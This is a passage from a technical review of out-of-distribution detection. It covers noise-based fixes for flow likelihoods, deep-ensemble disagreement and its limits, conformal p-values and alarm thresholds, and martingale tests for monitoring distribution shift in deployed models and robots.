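*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* proposes a repair based on the entropy explanation. If a model rates house numbers as likely because their entropy is low, adding random noise should make it rate them as less likely. This prediction held for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, where adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range to only the SVHN images raised the AUROC to nearly 1. A person could still read the numbers, so this is good evidence that fine detail,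 not content, controls the likelihood.

A detector in service doesn't know which images to perturb. The method therefore compares each input with stored features of the training images, taken from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. If λ is the highest cosine similarity, the method adds noise with standard deviation

(1 − λ)α

where α sets the overall strength, and then calculates the likelihood of the noisy image. Inputs that resemble nothing in the training data get the most noise. The table gives AUROC with the residual flow, including a version that discards the image and gives the flow nothing but the noise.

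| Familiar data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity λ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The repair also works on the reversed pair, where the complexity correction and likelihood ratios sometimes failed. But the similarity alone did at least as well in every row. In the noise-only version, the only information the flow receives about the image is the strength of the noise, which is λ in another form. The good results therefore come mostly from the pretrained encoder.

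The paper also tests a less informative similarity score by replacing the real similarities with random values that separate familiar from foreign inputs with an AUROC of about 0.76. Combining these values with the flow raises the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the familiar data in that test were SVHN, where the flow's plain likelihood already reached at least 0.995 without any noise, so the combination was much worse than the likelihood alone.

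Stronger evidence for keeping the flow comes from tests on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption. The combined method matched or beat cosine similarity alone when a corruption noticeably changed the images' entropy, while similarity alone did better on geometric changes that mostly preserved entropy. A flow may therefore be worth keeping if the expected changes include noise or similar corruption. To detect the unfamiliar datasets in the table, an engineer who already has the encoder can use cosine similarity without the generative model.

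## Scoring an input by disagreement among several models

A disagreement score depends on how much several models' answers to the same input differ, whereas distance and density scores depend on where the input lies relative to the training data. If the answers differ widely, the training data probably did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

The usual method is the *deep ensemble*, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed as a way to estimate uncertainty. An engineer trains several copies of one network, five by default, on the full training set. Each copy, or *member*, starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. The ensemble averages the members' class probabilities to produce its answer, and the score measures how much the members'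 predictions differ. Training each member on its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks usually do better with more data.

This procedure does not compare the input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the models respond differently to them, and that engineers have to check by experiment whether they do.

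### Why members should disagree far from the data

For example, suppose that f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and that x₂ = 0 in every training example. Training adjusts w₁ until the model fits the data, but w₂ has no effect on the training error, so it stays at its random starting value. All members then agree at (5, 0), which resembles the training data. At (1, 3), the predictions of any two members differ by three times the difference between their starting values of w₂. If these starting values have standard deviation α, the variance of the predictions is α²x₂².

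Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that, for models that fit their training data exactly, the variance of the predictions at an input x is α²‖P_N x‖². Here P_N x is the part of x that the training data leave undetermined, and α is a setting that engineers choose for other reasons. Disagreement among these models is therefore a kind of distance from the training data, but its scale depends on α. Doubling α doubles the spread of the predictions without changing what anyone knows about the input.

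Other training choices can remove the disagreement entirely. One is *weight decay*, which many engineers use to pull every weight towards zero during training. In the two-input model, it would shrink w₂ to zero in every member. Their predictions would then agree at (1, 3) as closely as at (5, 0), although the training examples give no information about the effect of x₂.

### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

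Models in an ensemble can be uncertain without disagreeing. If a photograph shows both a desk and a chair, every model may split its probability between those two reasonable labels. Li and colleagues found that scores based on a single classifier's uncertainty separated ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An ensemble makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of a set of class probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄,

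H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + disagreement

The left side is the *predictive entropy*, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which researchers call *aleatoric* uncertainty and attribute to ambiguity in the data. The remainder is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member. Researchers call it *epistemic* uncertainty and attribute it to the model's lack of knowledge.

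The table works this out, in bits, for four members and two classes.

| Probability each member gives to class A | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average prediction, so they also have the same predictive entropy. In the last row, all the members are certain of the same class, so every score is zero whether or not they are right.

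When an ensemble predicts a quantity, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the total variance is the average of the σ_m² plus the variance of the μ_m. Suppose four members estimate the distance to a runway as 980, 980, 1,020 and 1,020 metres, each with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The average variance is 900 and the variance of the means is 400, so the total is 1,300 and the overall standard deviation is about 36 metres. The standard deviation of the means alone, 20 metres, would understate the likely error.

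### Early tests on unfamiliar and corrupted data

Lakshminarayanan's team trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters from NotMNIST. Their main comparison was with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which uses a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Leaving it on afterwards and running the same input several times produces varying outputs that can serve as an ensemble. Predictive entropy on the letters rose much faster with the number of ensemble members than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still gave some letters very confident labels. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles also improved accuracy on ImageNet, where the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

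In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison under covariate shift. They corrupted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, each at five strengths. They measured the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, summed over the classes. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets.

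| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier score | Calibration error | ImageNet: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Dropout before last layer only | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 |

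Recalibration uses held-out familiar data to adjust a network's confidence. It worked well for mild corruption, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption got stronger. The ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. Ensembles also did best on a genetic sequence test, in which networks trained on 10 classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 others. Even so, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct.

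These results made ensembles the standard choice, but they are weak evidence that disagreement among the members can flag inputs outside the training data. Both teams mainly evaluated the averaged prediction, which improves when averaging cancels the members' errors. A detector could get the same benefit from any model that makes better predictions.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

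Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement among models provides information that a single network doesn't. They trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and measured disagreement as the variance of the class probabilities across members. As expected, disagreement was higher on images shifted from the training data. But when they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were, on average, equally uncertain, the difference in disagreement fell to a few percentage points or less. Disagreement had risen on shifted images because each member was less certain, which a single network's output would also show.

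They also showed that the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes, equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging the members. Suppose there are two classes, and two members are certain of the right one while two are certain of the wrong one. Their Brier scores are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 1. The averaged prediction scores 0.5, an improvement of 0.5. The variance is 0.25 for each class, which also sums to 0.5.

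Enlarging a single network produced much the same improvement on each image as using an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. Across images, their improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the width of their networks did not help under medium or strong corruption. The two findings are compatible because Abe's team chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble. They concede that training such a network isn't always straightforward.

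All the study's shifted test sets contained the same classes as the training data, so it provides little evidence about detecting new classes. Later work suggests that disagreement is more useful for other kinds of foreign input. *probly* (2026), which presents software for comparing uncertainty methods, reports that an ensemble clearly outperformed a single ResNet-50 at separating ImageNet from other datasets. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested five networks trained on records of adult intensive-care patients, with newborns as the foreign data. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for softmax confidence. This modest gain comes from one trained ensemble, so part of it may be due to chance.

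The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once engineers calibrate the individual members. A fair test should therefore compare an ensemble with a well-calibrated single network, preferably one larger than each member.

### Members that agree too much

Most evidence in favour of ensembles comes from image classifiers. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by passing information between neighbouring points. In image recognition, an ensemble typically gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. On the paper's eight graph datasets, the gain was below 1% for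 classification and usually about 5% for predicting quantities, and ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

The worst case was a road network in California, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds between sensors. The ensemble's speed estimates were more accurate than a constant guess, but its uncertainty estimates were so poor that its probabilities scored worse than those of the constant guess with one fixed spread for every location (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the sensors, where the training data were.

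Vieira and colleagues explain this with a limit on how much the members can differ. At the labelled points, every member fits the data, so the differences between members are close to zero. Predictions in these networks also change slowly from one point to its neighbours, so the differences cannot grow quickly either. If the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance over all points is at most

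(ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, E_min is the lowest roughness that predictions can have while fitting the labels, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the labelled ones. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Close agreement in such a model may result from its architecture and give little evidence that the answer is right.

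Disagreement may also fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs when the models are large. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) considers ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member averages k independent predictors, the variance between members is proportional to 1/k, so members that average 100 predictors have a tenth of the standard deviation of single predictors. The paper argues that a large network may act like such an average internally, so separately trained copies of it would agree even where the data are sparse.

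Agreement among the models is most dangerous when they all make the same mistake. Wu and Klabjan (2021), in *Logit-based Uncertainty Measure in Classification*, trained an ensemble on MNIST digits and tested it on 60,000 pictures of clothing. Every predicted label was wrong, yet a large share of the predictions had low uncertainty. Li's team trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. They tested only one network, but copies of it trained on the same images could easily learn to make the same mistake.

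Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much error the members share. They divide a model's avoidable error, the part that a perfect predictor would not make, into two pieces:

average member's avoidable error = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + ensemble's avoidable error

The avoidable error of an ensemble's members, meaning their loss above that of a perfect predictor, can be split into two parts. The first grows with disagreement and is zero when all members agree. The second includes the errors that members share, which comparing them cannot reveal. Both parts shrink as models grow. In one family of language models, ten times as many parameters reduced the first by about 31% and the second by about 42%, according to the fitted curves. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error.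 In the same study, ensembles competed better with a single larger model of the same total size as that size increased. The shares are uncertain because nobody knows the loss of a perfect predictor of text.

### Does more familiar data make disagreement useless?

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that disagreement cannot measure whether an input is foreign. A *Bayesian* model keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights, and ensembles are often seen as a rough version of this. As familiar data accumulate, the distribution narrows around one set of weights. With unlimited data, only that set would remain, and disagreement would be zero for every input, including foreign ones. A detector based on disagreement would therefore get worse as engineers collected more training data.

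They trained a single layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They then approximated the distribution over that layer's weights with a Gaussian (a *Laplace approximation*). As they added training examples, the distribution narrowed and the model got worse at detecting foreign inputs, until it did about as well as an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights.

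The experiment is a favourable case for the argument, because only the last layer was uncertain and ordinary examples can determine its weights. In the two-input model above, no amount of data with x₂ = 0 would determine w₂. Young gives an example in which more training data of the same type never reduces the uncertainty. Every training input is of type 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label for type 1 is fixed but unknown, either 0 or 1. A single example of type 1 would remove the uncertainty about that label, but a million more examples of type 0 would leave it at one full bit. A correct Bayesian calculation would keep that uncertainty, but an ensemble might not, since Young also proves that some training methods drive disagreement to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

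Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among small language models they trained hardly changed with additional data after an initial phase. In a family of public models, disagreement was also higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text. So the collapse that Li's team describes is not inevitable at realistic data sizes, although language models may differ from image classifiers in this respect.

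A defender of ensembles can also reply that disagreement was meant to find inputs the model may get wrong, not to test where they came from. This is a good defense under covariate shift, where a missing alarm does no harm if the answers are still right. It fails for new classes, because every member may classify a dog as a truck, giving a wrong answer with no alarm.

Disagreement also misses some likely errors. In the first row of the four-member table, disagreement is zero, but if the probabilities are accurate, any answer will be wrong half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared measures on ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from foreign images most reliably. For choosing which inputs to decline, the best measure was one matched to the kind of error that matters in the task. *probly*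 similarly reports that the ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at detecting foreign data, but not at declining uncertain inputs. Someone who wants alarms on likely errors should therefore test predictive entropy as well as disagreement, for instance by measuring the error rate on the inputs accepted under each score.

### Running cost and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of k members needs k times the training, storage and computation of one network. Engineers can train and run the members in parallel, which saves time but not total computation. In the table, m is the amount of resources the full network needs, and d is the much smaller amount its last layer needs.

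| Method | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | m | m |
| Ensemble of k | km | km |
| Dropout, k passes | km | m |
| Dropout before last layer, k passes | m + (k − 1)d | m |

Dropout saves storage and training but still needs k passes through the network. Applying it only before the last layer removes almost all of the extra computation, but in Ovadia's tests on CIFAR-10 this was hardly better than a single network. Replacing the fixed weights of the last layer with fitted bell curves did no better than the single network, with a median Brier score of 0.431 against 0.425. Both methods use one set of features for every pass, so if those features make a dog look like a truck, varying the last layer is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

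Other substitutes share weights or computation among the members. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles, whose developers aimed for similar uncertainty estimates with much less computing. Engineers can also train one network most of the way and then branch it into several. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls predictably as the shared part of training gets longer. They expect the same loss of disagreement in ensembles that add small sets of trained weights to one finished language model, a common way to save money.

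Some projects already have several models from *cross-validation*, in which each model trains on a different portion of the data and engineers test it on the rest. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that several studies of medical image segmentation treat disagreement among such models as if it came from a deep ensemble. But these models differ in their training data as well as their random starts, so results from one kind of ensemble may not apply to the other. An auditor should ask how the models were made and see the disagreement score tested on the same models that will run in service.

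## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal methods

A Mahalanobis distance of 40 or a log-likelihood of −3,000 means little on its own, because every score has its own scale. An engineer needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm, preferably one with a known false-alarm rate. Conformal methods provide such a threshold for any score by ranking each new input's score among the scores of familiar inputs that the engineer kept out of training.

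### From a score to a p-value

The engineer first fixes the score, including any network it depends on, and then computes it for a *calibration set* of n familiar inputs that played no part in training. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

A 5% rule raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less. If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013, which raises an alarm. With 60 such scores, p would be 0.061, which would not. For this calibration set, the rule is the same as raising an alarm whenever the new score is above the 50th-highest calibration score.

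Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use this p-value in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* to test whether a new input comes from the same source as the calibration data. A familiar input has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm if it and the calibration inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If no scores are tied, exchangeability makes a familiar input's score equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The rule raises an alarm only if the score is among the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only make p larger, so they cannot raise this chance.

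The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it applies to distance, density and disagreement scores, and it doesn't require an accurate model of the data.

The two 1s in the formula count the new input itself. Without them, a 5% rule with 20 calibration scores would raise an alarm even when one of those scores was higher than the new one, and the false-alarm rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. With them, the new score has to exceed all 20, and the rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. Because p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a 0.1% rule needs at least 999 calibration inputs to raise any alarm.

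### How the rate varies between calibration sets

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one, and its 50th-highest score may be somewhat too high or too low. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate that results. For continuous scores and a rule at level α, it is a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% rule, this is Beta(50, 950), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of

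√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half would give a rate above 5%. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, for other sizes.

| Calibration inputs | 5% rule | 1% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 999 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) reports a test of this on images of house numbers. The researchers made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, applied a 10% rule to each set, and measured the resulting false-alarm rate on the more than 520,000 images outside it. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution. Novello and colleagues point out that published AUROCs also vary with the sample of test images, and propose a corrected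 version that is unlikely to overstate performance.

An auditor who wants assurance about one specific detector can ask for a stricter threshold. With 999 calibration scores, moving the threshold from the 50th-highest score to the 41st-highest keeps the actual false-alarm rate at or below 5% for about nine calibration sets in ten. For engineers who have not chosen a threshold in advance, Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence. At 90% confidence with 1,000 calibration inputs, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

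### What the false-alarm rate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. The share of foreign inputs that a detector catches at that rate depends on the score. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the rank argument would still hold and a 5% rule would raise alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, but it would also catch only 5% of foreign ones. If the score were the pixel likelihood from a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the rule would probably catch even fewer images of house numbers, because the flow assigns them higher likelihoods than familiar photographs.

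The p-value also has no built-in connection to the model's errors, because the formula uses neither the model's answer nor the correct one. A p-value of 0.013 does not mean a 1.3% chance that the input is familiar or that the model is right. Measuring how often alarms coincide with errors requires separate tests on labelled data.

*Conformal prediction sets* are easy to confuse with conformal outlier tests, but they involve the model's answer. A prediction set is a list of possible labels for one input. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the usual formula, which computes a p-value for each possible label by comparing the input and that label with calibration inputs and their correct labels. With a 5% rule, the set contains every label whose p-value is above 0.05, and it includes the correct label at least 95% of the time on average. This guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be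 exchangeable, as Novello and colleagues note.

An outlier test limits the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm, and that limit still holds when foreign inputs arrive too. A prediction set, by contrast, is meant to contain the correct label for 95% of all inputs, and its coverage can fall far below that under shift. If a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks receives a picture of a dog, its prediction set cannot contain the right label and may contain only "cat", which would suggest high confidence. Researchers have extended prediction sets to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new conditions, but choosing the weights requires some knowledge of those conditions.

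### How many alarms are right

Even a detector with a good score and a reliable false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them are foreign, and a 5% rule catches 80% of the foreign ones. The detector correctly raises 80 alarms on the 100 foreign inputs. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 familiar inputs. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right. In general,

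share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of inputs that are foreign, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and α is the false-alarm rate. With the same detector, 64% of alarms would be right if 10% of inputs were foreign, but fewer than 2% would be right if 0.1% were foreign. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% in the original example would raise the share to 45% if the detector still caught 80% of foreign inputs, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer.

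If inputs arrive in batches, engineers can directly control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. To keep this rate below a target q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rq/m. It then raises alarms on the r inputs with the smallest p-values.

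This procedure can require a large calibration set. For 10,000 inputs and a 10% target, it raises r alarms only if the r-th smallest p-value is at most r/100,000. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure raises either at least 100 alarms or none.

All the p-values in a batch also depend on the same calibration set, so they are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. But *Fisher's combination test*, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any foreign inputs, does not keep its stated error rate. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, its false-alarm rate is about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

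Bates and colleagues tested the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on seven public datasets, using batches in which 10% of the inputs were outliers. They set the target false discovery rate at 20% and used a correction that makes the procedure less conservative. The table gives averages for five of the datasets, including the share of outliers caught with the adjusted p-values.

| Dataset | False discovery rate | Outliers caught | Caught with adjusted p-values |
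|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

On ALOI, the procedure met its target easily but caught almost no outliers. The Digits results show that the stronger guarantee can substantially reduce the number of outliers caught when the score separates them only moderately well.

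### Combining evidence from successive frames

A driving or landing system cannot wait for a batch of 10,000 inputs. But at 20 camera frames per second, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate per frame would raise one false alarm per second on average. Engineers therefore combine evidence from several frames before raising an alarm.

One way to do this is to bet against the assumption that the inputs are familiar. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each input by a factor that depends on the p-value. In the *power martingale*, the factor is εp^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the inputs are familiar, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. (A *martingale* is the wealth of a gambler who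 makes only fair bets.) By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. An alarm that goes off when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being raised falsely. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start would bring the wealth to 25 and set it off.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this for a wide range of betting rules, provided the data are exchangeable. Video frames usually aren't, because each frame resembles the one before it. A familiar but rare sight, such as an unusual road sign, can therefore produce a run of small p-values.

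*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested martingales in a driving simulator, using *inductive conformal anomaly detection*, which ranks each new score against a separate calibration set, as above. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car so that an emergency braking system could respond. It was trained on 8,160 images with rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100, and another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. Heavier rain changed the images but not how the car handled. In one simulated drive, it caused a collision and distance errors of almost 11 metres, compared with an average error of 0.56 metres on familiar test images.

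The experiment compared two scores. The first was the distance of a frame's features from a central point, combined over the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. The second used a variational autoencoder to generate several versions of each frame and measured how much they differed from the original. A further rule accumulated this evidence over time. Both methods detected heavy rain in all 92 drives where it occurred and raised 0 to 2 false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or about a second at most.

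These are good results, but conformal theory does not guarantee them. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are dependent and that, without the short window, the martingale would keep growing with the distance score even on familiar drives. They chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, so the false-alarm counts apply to this simulator and these settings. The distance score took about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 75 milliseconds with 20 variations, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

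A second experiment shows that an alarm does not always mean a failure. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 105 attacks in which lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Treating a whole run as one input

Calibrating on complete runs also avoids the dependence between frames. The engineer records the highest score in each of n successful runs and ranks the highest score of a new run among them. Frames within a run can depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses this approach to limit the chance of wrongly flagging a successful run, and describes it as simple but conservative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly sets the threshold for each robot task at the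 90th percentile of the calibration runs' highest scores.

The threshold can also change during a run, since some stages of a task may normally produce higher scores than others. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) measures how far each calibration run deviates from the average run over time and sets its threshold from the largest deviations. It uses the plain percentile without the "+1" correction, so it treats the stated error rate as approximate.

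Calibrating on runs makes the effective sample much smaller, because a thousand frames from one run count as one observation. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) had 45 successful and 37 failed videos to calibrate a robot that reads industrial gauges. With 45 runs, a threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate has an actual rate with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

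The system uses two models, one trained on successful videos and one on known kinds of failure. Each model predicts the next frame, and its prediction error is the score. A video whose scores exceed both thresholds counts as foreign. A video that exceeds only the failure model's threshold counts as a success, and one that exceeds only the success model's threshold counts as a known failure. The table shows the share of test videos that the system classified correctly at three thresholds.

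| Percentile of calibration scores | Foreign | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95th | 77% | 89% | 76% |
| 100th | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Raising the thresholds made the system worse at recognising successes too, because a successful video has to exceed the failure model's threshold. Ho and colleagues say they cannot assume the conformal guarantee holds, since lighting, operators and hardware may change after calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to prepare a robot's failure detector for such changes by adding altered examples to both the training and calibration data. These examples also change the population to which the stated false-alarm rate applies, so an auditor should check that they resemble what the robot will encounter.

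### Monitoring for a lasting change

Some monitors run for months and look for a lasting change in the inputs, such as a new scanner or a deteriorating lens. The classical martingale test ranks each input among all those seen so far. After a change, the comparison set starts to include changed inputs, which makes later ones look normal and weakens the evidence of the change. Comparing each input with a fixed calibration set avoids this but makes successive ranks dependent, even when the inputs are independent.

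Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out this dependence exactly. Suppose there are four calibration scores, which divide the scale into five gaps. The first new familiar score is equally likely to fall into each gap, so it has a 1/5 chance of landing above all four. If it does, there are now five scores and six equally likely places for the next one, two of which are above all the calibration scores. The chance has risen to 1/3. In general, the chance that the t-th new score falls into gap j is

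(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. A test that kept assuming a chance of 1/5 could gain wealth from familiar inputs alone. Kuang and Xia's test bets against the correct chances, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with severe corruption, such as blur and fog, using the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. The table shows how many corrupted images each test needed to detect the change in 80% of trials. The last row shows an earlier method that uses a fixed calibration set and applies a penalty to every bet to account for uncertainty about that set.

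| Test | 20 calibration images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and Xia | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Growing comparison set | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed set with penalty | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

Kuang and Xia prove that a small calibration set limits the chance of detecting a change for any test that controls false alarms without assumptions about the data's distribution, no matter how long the test runs. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 and shift by 0.5, a test at the 5% level with 20 calibration inputs can have at most a 72% chance of ever detecting the change. The limit exists because collecting more new data improves the estimate of the new distribution but not of the old one.

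A long normal period causes a different problem for the method with a penalty. The gambler loses money while nothing is wrong and has to win it back after the change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin at different times, so some of it is still intact when the change comes. With 1,000 reference images from ImageNet and 8,000 normal images before the change, their test typically took 51 images to detect corruption, compared with 245 for the earlier method. They also prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

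Real inputs often drift in harmless ways, which also breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees assume. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore treats its false-alarm rate as a target, not a guarantee, and checks it on test streams. It also has no proof that the rate holds when a fixed reference set is used repeatedly. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values to make monitoring more adaptive.

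A monitor can also miss a harmful change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated changes in how common each class was and ran 50 martingale tests in each scenario. Only a small fraction detected a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, even when the shift came after a period of normal data. The tests could detect only changes that affected the scores.

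### Choosing a threshold to catch errors

A conformal rule keeps false alarms to a chosen rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate should be 1%, 5% or 20%. If the purpose is to catch the model's errors, an engineer could instead tune the threshold on examples the model got right and examples it got wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well this works when the engineer doesn't know what kind of foreign input to expect.

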